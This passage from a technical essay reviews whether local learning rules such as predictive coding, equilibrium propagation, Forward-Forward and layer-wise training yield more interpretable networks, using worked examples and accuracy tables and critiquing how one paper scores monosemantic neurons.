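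Another way to get the gradient is to freeze the predictions at their forward-pass values while the activities settle. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden error settles at 2, and the updates are exactly 2 and 0.5. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, points out that this version is algorithmically equivalent to backpropagation and therefore questions whether it is a more plausible model of the brain. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the convergence result beyond simple stacks of layers and built predictive coding versions of convolutional and recurrent networks.

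These results depend on weakening the target or altering how the network settles. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) finds that ordinary predictive coding also approaches backpropagation when a network is much wider than it is deep. In linear networks, the settled energy equals the usual loss divided by a number s that depends on the weights. In the chain, s = 1 + w2² = 5, so the loss of 0.5 gives the settled energy of 0.1 in the table. If the weights are scaled to keep wide networks stable, s approaches 1 as the width grows, and the relative difference between the predictive coding and backpropagation gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

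Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz saw the same close agreement in nonlinear convolutional networks and small transformers, as long as the activities had time to settle. They trained for only 100 steps, so these experiments compare gradients rather than finished networks. Still, large language models are usually at least ten times wider than they are deep, and using predictive coding to train models of that shape might well amount to a slower way of doing backpropagation.

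Predictive coding and backpropagation may produce similar networks even where their gradients differ. The energy can reach zero only if every prediction is exact, and then the forward pass gives the correct output. So although each layer appears to have its own goal, predictive coding has the same perfect solutions as ordinary training, and the rule can only influence which one the network reaches. In the chain, predictive coding with very small weight changes ends near w1 = 0.92 and w2 = 2.18, almost the same place as gradient descent, whereas the copying goal forced w1 to 1.

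### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues consider the difference from backpropagation an advantage. They argue that earlier work set up predictive coding networks unnaturally to make them imitate backpropagation. When a network settles fully, its hidden neurons move towards the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent. They call this prospective configuration.

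Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. We can model this with one hidden neuron that receives the sight of the river as input and predicts both the sound and the smell. If the input and all three weights are 1, both predictions are 1, but the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

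Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from that neuron to the sound output. Lowering the first weight also weakens the smell prediction, which was correct. For small steps, the expected smell falls half as much as the expected sound.

In predictive coding, the hidden neuron settles at 2/3. The smell prediction is then 1/3 too low, so the weight from the hidden neuron to the smell increases. This offsets most of the drop in the expected smell, which falls only a seventh as much as the expected sound. Song and colleagues measure this interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the direction of the target. In this example, target alignment is 0.89 with backpropagation and 0.99 with predictive coding.

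In their experiments with a 15-layer network on an image classification task, test error fell faster with predictive coding than with backpropagation, and the advantage grew with depth. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. They also report advantages for predictive coding when a network learns from one example at a time, has few examples, or has to learn several tasks in turn. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the reduced interference in linear networks and extends it to networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer.

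The results on wide networks suggest that this advantage has limits. If the two gradients become the same as a network widens, any benefit from their difference must also disappear. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz also examined a related benefit, that predictive coding can escape flat regions of the loss faster. This occurs in networks that are deeper than they are wide, where training becomes unstable as the networks grow.

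Reducing interference also does not necessarily make neurons more specialized. In the bear example, predictive coding protects the smell prediction by adjusting a weight, but the network uses the same hidden neuron to predict both the sound and the smell before and after learning.

### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. It applies to systems that settle into a state of minimum energy, including Hopfield networks (networks of neurons with symmetric connections) and physical devices such as circuits of resistors. Training compares two settled states:

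- In the free phase, the input is fixed and the system settles by minimising its energy E. The output is its prediction.
- In the nudged phase, the system settles again with a small extra term, minimising E + βC. Here C is the cost of the output error and β is a small number, so the output moves slightly towards the target.

Equilibrium propagation estimates the gradient by taking the derivative of the energy with respect to each weight in the free and nudged states, subtracting the free value from the nudged one, and dividing by β. In a Hopfield network, each weight changes in proportion to (s_i s_j in the nudged phase − s_i s_j in the free phase)/β, where s_i and s_j are the activities of the two neurons it connects.

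The method works because influence in such a system is equal in both directions. If a small push on the output moves a hidden neuron by some amount, the same push on the hidden neuron would move the output by that amount. The response to the nudge therefore shows how strongly each hidden neuron affects the output, which is what backpropagation calculates in its backward pass. This symmetry comes from the connections. In the layered networks of *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025), each layer receives signals from the next through the same weights that carry signals forward. A circuit can do this without a second copy of the weights, because a resistor conducts equally well both ways.

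Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, applied equilibrium propagation to predictive coding networks, where the free phase needs only one forward pass. They nudged the output instead of fixing it at the target. Their best results came from a centred scheme, which compares a nudge towards the target with an equal nudge away from it, so that the largest approximation errors cancel. The chain shows this effect, with the figures for equilibrium propagation already divided by β.

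| Method | Update to w1 | Update to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| Predictive coding, output held at 2 | 0.400 | 0.180 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.01 | 1.905 | 0.494 |
| Centred version, β = 0.01 and −0.01 | 2.005 | 0.499 |

An extremely strong nudge would hold the output at 2, as ordinary predictive coding does. In this network, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation therefore differ in how strong the nudge is, and a weak nudge gives backpropagation's gradient.

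### Accuracy and depth

Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced a standard set of models, datasets and tests in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) tested their own variant of predictive coding on the same architectures in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*. The table combines results from both papers. VGG-7 and VGG-9 are convolutional networks with seven and nine layers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

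| Network and data | Predictive coding | Centre-nudged version | Direct Kolen–Pollack version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 81.91% | 88.40% | 82.36% | 89.91% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75.33% | 87.19% | 81.95% | 90.02% |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 37.52% | 64.76% | 50.42% | 65.36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-100 | 39.57% | 58.92% | 53.80% | 65.51% |
| VGG-9, Tiny ImageNet | 21.78% | 31.50% | 35.04% | 45.51% |

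On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard predictive coding fell by more than six points when the network grew from seven layers to nine, while that of backpropagation stayed level. Casnici and colleagues give two reasons why depth is a problem. All the errors are zero after the forward pass, so the output error has to travel back one layer per settling step. It also shrinks at each step, by a factor that depends on how fast the activities change, so the early layers receive almost none of it.

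Their variant adds direct connections from the output to every hidden layer, as direct feedback alignment does, but also trains them. The network first uses these connections to make a preliminary change to its forward weights. The old activities then no longer match the new predictions, so every layer has an error immediately and one settling step is enough. Both the forward and the feedback weights update after that step. On Tiny ImageNet, this cut the time for one pass through the training data from at least 158 seconds to 54, compared with 38 for backpropagation.

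Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained much deeper networks, which were fully connected residual networks of up to 128 layers. They scaled each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth, which prevents activity from vanishing or exploding in the forward pass. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. But a three-layer predictive coding network in the 2024 benchmark had already reached 98.3% and 89.6%. The experiment shows that predictive coding can train very deep networks, but not that the extra layers are useful. It also did not solve a second problem. In deep networks, the energy is shaped like a long, narrow valley, so the activities take many steps to reach the bottom.

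Kerjan and colleagues have the strongest result on a large dataset. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 66.19%, against 67.65% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses 13.23% of the time, against 12.20% with backpropagation. Nonlinear direct feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by about eight points on ImageNet, though in a different network. Kerjan and colleagues ran everything on graphics processors, and they say it is unclear whether special hardware could run predictive coding networks efficiently.

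Their smaller experiments help separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the loss. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a five-layer network trained with squared error had an error rate of 70.8% with equilibrium propagation and 70.7% with backpropagation. With cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability given to the correct class, the rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. Switching to cross-entropy lowered the error rate by about 11 percentage points, far more than the difference of at most 0.2 points between the learning rules.

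These results are encouraging for engineers but discouraging for the interpretability hypothesis, because on datasets harder than MNIST the accurate versions of predictive coding tend to imitate backpropagation closely. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley did find that their networks trained well even after the settled energy had diverged from the usual loss, but only on the two easy datasets.

### Error neurons and hidden causes

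The main argument that predictive coding networks are easier to interpret is that their error neurons show where a prediction failed. In a classifier, however, these neurons are informative only during training. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019) explains that their activity falls to zero when the network makes a prediction without being given the answer. This happens whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the error neurons cannot warn a user about a mistake.

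When the correct answer is available, the error neurons show which hidden activities would need to change, but backpropagation provides the same information. With a weak nudge, the hidden and output errors in the chain, divided by β, are close to 2 and 1, which are backpropagation's error terms with the sign reversed. Although a brain needs somewhere to keep such signals, a researcher with access to the software can compute them for any network.

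Errors are more informative when the predictions run the other way, from the top layer down to the image, as in Rao and Ballard's model. The bottom layer holds an image, the hidden activities settle until they predict it as well as they can, and the top layer then holds a compressed description. The errors at the bottom form a map of the pixels that the network failed to predict, which could highlight a scratch or an unfamiliar object. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, offers a similar map if we subtract its output from the original image. Neither map shows what the hidden neurons represent in the parts of the image that they predicted well.

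Researchers often call the hidden activities "causes", meaning that activity at one level generates a prediction of the level below, not necessarily that it represents something in the world. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) compares these networks with older statistical methods such as factor analysis, which also explain data by hidden variables. These variables can predict the data very well without corresponding to any concept a person would recognise.

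Most of what we know about the learned causes comes from the early layers. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) notes that Rao and Ballard's three-level network developed responses like those of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular angles. Edge detectors are easy to name, but networks trained with backpropagation also have detectors that people can interpret. No study seems to have tested whether people can name what the deeper hidden neurons stand for. Work on larger networks has focused on accuracy, training time and agreement with backpropagation's gradient.

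We also shouldn't expect minimising the energy alone to produce readable neurons, because the energy can be just as low when each neuron responds to several features. Suppose two hidden neurons in a linear network represent two features separately, with activities (1, 0) for the first feature and (0, 1) for the second. If we rotate these activities by 45 degrees, they become about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons now respond to both features. Rotating the weights to match leaves every prediction and squared error unchanged, so the energy stays the same. Nonlinear neurons break this exact symmetry, but nothing in the energy favours neurons that match human concepts.

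Adding a sparsity penalty to the energy can distinguish the two arrangements. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute activities, each feature incurs a penalty of 1 in the separate arrangement and about 1.41 in the mixed one. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes networks that combine predictive coding with sparse coding, such as the Sparse Deep Predictive Coding of Boutin and colleagues (2021). These networks take their layers of predictions and errors from predictive coding, and the penalty and competition between neurons from sparse coding. If their hidden neurons turned out to be easier to name, the penalty would be a more likely explanation than predictive coding, and one can add the same penalty to a network trained with backpropagation.

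## Forward-Forward and other layer-by-layer training

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation still train every layer to improve the final output. Layer-by-layer methods instead train each layer separately on its own objective, with no error passed between layers. If layer-specific objectives make networks easier to interpret, the effect should appear in networks trained this way.

### A classifier for every layer

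Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained image classifiers one convolutional layer at a time. For each new layer, they took three steps:

1. Attach a temporary classifier to the layer's output.
2. Train the layer and the classifier together to predict the label, keeping all earlier layers frozen.
3. Discard the classifier and add the next layer.

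The last classifier stays as the end of the finished network. Backpropagation still carries the error from each temporary classifier into the layer below it, but never across the whole network.

Interpretability was part of their motivation. They argue that a global objective specifies only indirectly what an intermediate layer should do, so it is unclear how the layers work together. Their networks give each layer an explicit objective. In the simplest case, the temporary classifier is linear, meaning it scores each class by a weighted sum of the layer's activities, so the layer below it learns to make the classes as easy as possible to separate by such sums.

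They also tried temporary classifiers with one or two hidden layers. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Temporary classifier | Accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, trained one by one | Linear | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| Eight layers, trained one by one | One hidden layer | 65.7% | 86.3% |
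| Eight layers, trained one by one | Two hidden layers | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG-11, trained one by one | Two hidden layers | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11, trained with backpropagation | None | 67.9% | 88.0% |

The two VGG-11 networks have the same architecture and training schedule, and their accuracy differs by only 0.3 points. For comparison, Belilovsky and colleagues cite an ImageNet result in which feedback alignment reached 6.6% accuracy and backpropagation reached 50.9%.

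Stronger temporary classifiers help because training a layer only for immediate accuracy can discard features that later layers could use. Suppose an image belongs to a class when exactly one of two shapes is present. Neither shape alone nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the class, so a layer trained with a linear classifier gains nothing from detecting them. A classifier with a hidden layer can combine the two detections, so training with it encourages the layer to detect both shapes.

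But a stronger classifier also makes the layer's goal less clear. A layer trained with a linear classifier has to separate the classes. If the classifier has two hidden layers, the layer only has to produce features that a small neural network can use, and working out which features those are means interpreting that network, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. On ImageNet, the version with the linear classifier was the least accurate, more than 11 points behind the best one.

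Local goals do not have to involve a classifier. In *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) combined a classifier with a loss that makes a layer's activity similar for images of the same class. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) used no labels in Greedy InfoMax, which splits a network into modules and gives each a contrastive loss. This loss trains the module to pick out the representation of a neighbouring patch of the same image from those of unrelated patches, so it learns to keep whatever neighbouring patches have in common. Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to larger blocks of layers, with backpropagation inside each block. We can state each of these goals in a sentence, but neighbouring patches may share a texture, the lighting or an object, and we cannot tell from the goal which of these a given neuron detects.

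### What a readout at every layer shows

Layer-by-layer training produces a classifier at every layer, so one can see how the prediction changes with depth. In the eight-layer network with linear classifiers, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 23% at the first layer to about 80% at the last, with an almost linear rise over the first five layers. For a misclassified image, one could look for the layer at which a wrong class began to score higher than the correct one.

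Researchers can get the same readouts from a network trained with backpropagation by freezing it and fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to the activity of each layer. Belilovsky and colleagues note that earlier studies had already found that classes become easier to separate with depth in ordinary networks. Layer-by-layer methods train directly for this progression, which backpropagation produces as a by-product.

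Even the direct version can mislead. Belilovsky and colleagues compared linear readouts on CIFAR-10 from networks trained with different temporary classifiers. Networks trained with linear classifiers had the best readouts in the early layers, but the others had better readouts in later layers. The early layers of these other networks must have held information that later layers could use but a linear readout could not. Like the classifiers that Lin and colleagues trained on each layer, a readout also does not show how the information is distributed across neurons.

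### NoProp

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) goes further by fixing in advance what the activity between blocks will represent. It uses an idea from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each NoProp block removes noise from a label.

Each label is a list of numbers, one per class, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. During training, each block receives an image and its label with random noise added, and learns to predict the clean label. The noisy labels come from the training data rather than from another block's output, so the blocks can train independently.

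To classify a new image, the network starts with a list of random numbers and passes it through ten blocks in turn. Each block takes a weighted sum of its own prediction and the list it received, then adds a little new noise. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and a block halfway through receives the list (0.2, 0.4, 0.3) along with a picture of a cat. Its prediction is (0.9, 0.1, 0). With typical weights for that stage, 0.24 for the prediction and 0.75 for the incoming list, the result before the added noise is about (0.37, 0.32, 0.23), which moves cat from last place to first.

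Li and colleagues say that NoProp arguably does not learn representations at all, because the user designs them. The representation between blocks is fully interpretable, since every number is the current evidence for a named class. This is partly because the architecture makes each block output a weighted combination of class labels. The local loss also forces the "cat" entry to track cats in every block. Li and colleagues used the same blocks for their backpropagation baseline, but there a final layer can rearrange the numbers, so nothing forces that entry to track cats before the final layer.

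Each of the ten blocks is still hard to interpret. It is a small convolutional network that receives the whole image and predicts the label, and backpropagation still trains the layers within it. The outputs passed between blocks are readable, but an observer who sees (0.37, 0.32, 0.23) can tell only that the network leans towards cat, not whether it relied on the ears or the sofa.

The design loses little accuracy on small images. NoProp reached 99.47% on MNIST, 79.25% on CIFAR-10 and 45.93% on CIFAR-100, against 99.46%, 79.92% and 45.85% for backpropagation, and it used about half as much memory on CIFAR-10. The comparison is nearly matched, but the baseline is weak for CIFAR-10, where Belilovsky and colleagues reached 89.7% with an ordinary five-layer network and backpropagation. Li and colleagues trained without artificially varied copies of the images, and they gave the baseline NoProp's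 unusual architecture. Their results therefore do not show whether designed representations would match the accuracy of learned ones in a network built for accuracy.

### Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, and each layer has its own objective (*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025). One pass uses positive data, such as an image combined with its correct label, and the other uses negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. The label usually occupies a few pixels of the image.

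Each layer learns to be highly active on positive data and less active on negative data. The measure of activity, called goodness, is the sum of the squared activities of the layer's neurons. The layer's estimate that an input is positive is

p = σ(Σ h_j² − θ)

where h_j is the activity of neuron j, θ is a fixed threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if three neurons have activities (3, 1, 0), their goodness is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10. With a threshold of 8, the layer assigns a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 that the input is positive.

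If the input is positive, training raises each incoming weight in proportion to the activity arriving through it, multiplied by 2(1 − p) × h_j. This factor is 0.72, 0.24 and 0 for the three neurons. If the input is negative, training lowers the weights instead, and the factor is 2p × h_j, which gives 5.28, 1.76 and 0. These factors are much larger because the layer assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. In both cases the most active neuron's weights change most, the inactive neuron's weights don't change, and nothing outside the layer affects the update.

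To classify an image, one can run it through the network once with each possible label and choose the label that produces the highest total goodness.

The method resembles the layer-wise classifiers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out that it in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. Their output weights are fixed and equal, so each network averages the squared activities. This avoids the weight transport problem because there are no learned output weights to copy into a backward path.

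A second layer could separate positive from negative inputs just by copying the first layer's activities. If positive inputs have a goodness of 10 in the first layer and negative ones a goodness of 2, the second layer would get the same scores without learning anything. Hinton therefore normalises the activities before passing them on, dividing them by their overall length. The activities (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) both become about (0.95, 0.32, 0), so the next layer receives only the relative activity of the neurons and not their goodness.

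*HCL-FF* (2026) describes normalisation as a dilemma. Without it, deeper layers inherit goodness and stop learning, but with it, nothing guarantees that the remaining pattern is meaningful. In an extreme case, a layer could put all its activity into one neuron for every input. That neuron's activity might separate positive from negative data perfectly, but after normalisation the layer would pass on the same vector (1, 0, 0) every time. *HCL-FF* therefore adds a contrastive loss that makes the normalised patterns similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes, while goodness controls only the amount of activity.

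Forward-Forward gives each layer an interpretable objective, but all the neurons in a layer share it, and goodness does not depend on which neuron produces the activity. Any interpretable division of labour between the neurons would have to emerge by itself.

### Sparse, category-specific activity

In *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2025) found that only a few neurons respond to any one input, and that these neurons form groups specific to a category. They compare these groups with the ensembles neuroscientists have observed in sensory areas of the cortex. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also describes sparse activity and specialised neurons, with clear boundaries between classes.

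This is the most promising observation so far for the interpretability hypothesis, because an observer has fewer neurons to examine for each image and can assign each one a category. Tosato and colleagues report that the sparse pattern does not typically arise under standard backpropagation, but can arise when backpropagation trains a network on the Forward-Forward objective. The sparsity therefore seems to come from the objective, which rewards high activity on positive data and low activity on negative data. Training each layer separately is not necessary.

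In ordinary networks, the last layer is nearly always the best one for classification. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that an earlier layer can be better in Forward-Forward networks, and that the same can happen with backpropagation when the loss uses goodness. The study also compared the two methods on a version of MNIST with only zeros and ones. The backpropagation network produced two easily separable clusters, while the Forward-Forward network had a region where the two digits overlapped. This shows that sparse activity and clean separation are different properties, although the evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional activity, which can distort distances.

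When the input includes the label, a neuron that responds only to threes might detect the digit's shape or the pixel that encodes "three". Either kind of neuron would look category-specific as long as the test images include their labels. Even if the neuron detects the shape, we learn little about the computation from it. The network already outputs the class, so finding a group of neurons that all mean "three" doesn't show which strokes led to that answer.

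Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, tries to explain why the activity becomes sparse. The document is a report for a research group, and Yang says explicitly that it is not a paper. It measures the sparsity of n activities by

S = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the activities and ‖h‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. S is 0 when all neurons are equally active and 1 when only one is active. For (3, 1, 0) it is about 0.64.

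Training on a single input cannot change this number in Yang's setting, because the update multiplies all the active neurons by the same factor. Sparsity changes only when several inputs affect the same neurons. As an illustration, suppose a positive input produces (3, 1, 0) and a similar negative one produces (2, 2, 0). Both inputs have length 1, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.9. One step that raises the first goodness and lowers the second, with a step size of 0.1, has the following effect:

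| Input | Activities before | Activities after | Sparsity before | Sparsity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (3, 1, 0) | (3.24, 0.84, 0) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Negative | (2, 2, 0) | (2.14, 1.78, 0) | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The first neuron responds more to the positive input, so its weights grow, while the second responds more to the negative input, so its weights shrink. Because the inputs are similar, each change affects the neuron's response to both, and the activity patterns for both inputs become sparser.

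Yang proves a general condition under which an input's activity becomes sparser after one such step, assuming a single, extremely wide layer and very small weight changes. The condition can be tested, but the proof does not guarantee that any particular dataset meets it. In the experiments, usually more than half of the inputs met it, in both the positive and the negative data, and Yang leaves open why. The theory does not cover the category-specific groups, which matter more for interpretation because a neuron that responds rarely can still respond to several unrelated things.

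### Recent variants and their accuracy

Researchers have since modified the architecture and the source of negative data. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) spreads the label over the whole image so that small convolutional filters can detect it at every position. It uses class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, and reports that the filters learn meaningful and complementary features. These maps work for any convolutional network, and they show where a network responds but not what it responds to.

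Papachristodoulou and colleagues removed Forward-Forward's need for negative data. Their channel-wise competitive version divides each layer's channels into one group per class and trains the group for the correct class to be more active than the others. Each neuron is therefore assigned a class from the start, much as hidden units were by modulo routing in error diffusion.

Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), needs no labels. It forms a positive example by combining an image with itself and a negative one by combining two different images. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, adapt this method and report the following accuracies:

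| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 65.86% |
| Forward-Forward | 94.0% | 60.6% | not given | not given |
| Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward | 98.2% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward | 98.4% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 49.9% |

The newest method's accuracy gap is less than half a point on MNIST, but about 12 points on CIFAR-10, 16 on CIFAR-100 and 23 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with few labelled examples. It leads the older self-contrastive version by at most 1.7 points, even though only the newest method uses class labels during training.

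Reported figures for the original algorithm also vary. Tang and colleagues give 94.0% for Hinton's method on MNIST, whereas Li and colleagues give 98.63%, which is higher than the table's 98.4% for the newest variant. The two papers may have taken results for different versions of the algorithm. Either way, the newest variant's MNIST result is not clear evidence of progress, and the harder datasets are a better guide.

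### Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward

Tang and colleagues make the boldest claim about interpretability in this family, that a local learning rule might produce monosemantic neurons in an artificial network. They start from the idea that local learning produces the brain's highly selective neurons, which are arranged in levels of increasing abstraction. They propose this approach as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which can miss concepts that no single direction in a network's activity expresses.

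For the interpretability experiments, Tang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. They leave CLIP unchanged and use the method to train a separate three-layer module on these embeddings.

The module has a group of neurons for every coarse category, such as dogs or vehicles. They used the ten classes of STL-10 and around 300 coarse categories for ImageNet. Groups share no weights, so the module is a set of separate three-layer networks, one per category. Training has three parts:

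- For a positive example, add the embeddings of two different images from the same category. For a negative one, add the embeddings of two images from different categories.
- Pass the sum through the group for the category in question, and compute the goodness G of each layer as the average squared activity of that group's neurons.
- Train each layer separately to minimise −log σ(G_pos − θ_pos) − log σ(θ_neg − G_neg), where G_pos and G_neg are the goodness for positive and negative examples and the two θs are thresholds.

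The first term is small when positive pairs have high goodness, and the second when negative pairs have low goodness.

Tang and colleagues' loss trains the dog group to distinguish dogs from everything else. A negative pair contains an image from another category, and the group has to respond less to it than to a positive pair. The two kinds of pair differ systematically only in whether the second image belongs to the category. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' argument that a group never encounters samples from other categories, so it cannot learn what separates dogs from vehicles and has to discover differences among dogs, such as breeds.

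To see what this rewards, suppose the dog group has two neurons. In the first arrangement, both have an activity of 1 for any dog. In the second, one responds only to poodles and the other only to labradors. In both arrangements, neither neuron responds to trucks, and adding two images adds the activities they produce.

| Pair | Goodness if both neurons detect dogs | Goodness if each detects one breed |
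|---|---|---|
| Poodle + poodle | 4 | 2 |
| Poodle + labrador | 4 | 1 |
| Poodle + truck | 1 | 0.5 |

Both arrangements separate the positive pairs from the negative one, but general dog detectors do so by a wider margin. The loss allows neurons to specialise in breeds but does not encourage it. If real groups do specialise, the cause is more likely to be their random starting weights or the way CLIP arranges its embeddings.

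The module's equations also include no normalisation between layers. The argument in *HCL-FF* implies that the second and third layers could therefore meet much of their goal by passing on the first layer's activity.

### What the monosemanticity scores measure

Tang and colleagues score a neuron by finding the 20 images to which it responds most strongly. The language model GPT-5.4-mini writes a caption for each image and then one sentence describing what the images have in common. GPT-5.4-mini and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then read the sentence and the captions and judge whether the sentence applies to each image. The neuron's score is the proportion of images to which it applies.

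Across 430 neurons, the average score was 0.829 from GPT-5.4-mini and 0.824 from Gemini-3-Flash, so a description fitted about 17 of the 20 images on average. The two models gave the same judgment 91% of the time, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because both usually answered yes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.687. Both models read captions from the same source, so their agreement does not show that the captions were accurate.

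The score doesn't penalize vague descriptions. If a neuron responds to any dog, the sentence "the image shows a dog" can earn a perfect score. The models write and test each description on the same 20 images, and never check whether it also fits images to which the neuron responds weakly. A fairer test would have a model use the description to predict the neuron's response to new images.

The choice of neurons raises the score further. Tang and colleagues used CLIP to rank neurons by how similar their top 20 images were, then selected the 20 highest-ranked neurons in each layer. Neurons with similar top images are easy to describe, so the average reflects the most consistent neurons, not the whole module. Ranking with CLIP also makes it easier for neurons to do well, because they take CLIP embeddings as input. A neuron that responds to one region of the embedding space will tend to have top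 images that CLIP rates as similar.

Ordinary networks trained with backpropagation contain neurons that would pass such a selection. *PURE* (2024) used CLIP in much the same way to measure how consistent the neurons of standard ResNet image classifiers are. Among 2,048 neurons in one layer, it found some whose top images closely resembled one another, including one neuron for human arms and one for crowds. A few hundred others seemed to mix at least two features. The 20 most consistent neurons in that layer might also score well.

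It is also unclear where the figure of 430 neurons comes from. Taking 20 neurons from each of three layers in two modules would give 120, and no number of layers sampled this way would give 430, which is not a multiple of 20. The figure does match the 8,600 scored images, at 20 images per neuron. Tang and colleagues don't explain it in the main text or in the appendix, which contains only pictures of example features.

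Most importantly, Tang and colleagues don't compare the score with that of any other method, such as a sparse autoencoder, CLIP's own neurons, or the same module trained with backpropagation. They compare it only with a threshold of 0.5 from research on brain activity. A module with random weights would also be a useful comparison. CLIP places similar images close together, so even random neurons might have fairly consistent top images. Without such comparisons, we cannot tell whether 0.829 is high for this procedure, let alone whether local training is responsible for it.

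The claim that neurons become more abstract in deeper layers rests on selected examples. One first-layer neuron responds to eggnog. A second-layer neuron responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which share a function but look different. A third-layer neuron responds to water in the background, regardless of the foreground. Nobody has measured how abstract the neurons in each layer are on average. Since the early days of deep learning, researchers have also seen increasingly complex features in the deeper layers of networks trained with backpropagation.

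The last two examples also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. Chains, padlocks and necklaces probably belong to several of the 300 coarse categories, and water can appear behind almost anything. Each neuron was trained as part of the group for one category, yet it seems to respond most strongly to images outside that category. What it learned about the category therefore probably doesn't explain the whole concept. These images may already have been grouped together in CLIP's embeddings.

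Tang and colleagues measured classification accuracy on separate networks, which they trained from scratch on the images and did not score for monosemanticity. The results therefore do not confirm their claim that interpretability does not compromise performance. These networks are also about 12 points less accurate than backpropagation on CIFAR-10. The modules with interpretable neurons get all their information about images from CLIP, which OpenAI trained with backpropagation. If better controls confirmed the monosemanticity scores, the scores would show that a locally trained module can extract readable features from a network trained with backpropagation, as a sparse autoencoder can.

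## Hebbian learning without an error signal

Layer-by-layer methods give each layer its own loss to minimize, and most of them need labels or contrasting examples to define it. Hebbian rules need neither, so a layer can learn from unlabelled images without an error signal. If networks are hard to interpret because they are trained on a global error, networks trained with Hebbian rules should be noticeably easier to interpret.

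### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out that Hebb's book contains no equations, and that the term "Hebbian" has since conflated two ideas, that learning uses only local information and that it depends on the correlation between two neurons' activities.

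For a linear neuron with inputs x_i, weights w_i and output y = Σ w_i x_i, the usual formula and its best-known correction are

- Hebb: Δw_i = η y x_i
- Oja: Δw_i = η (y x_i − y² w_i)

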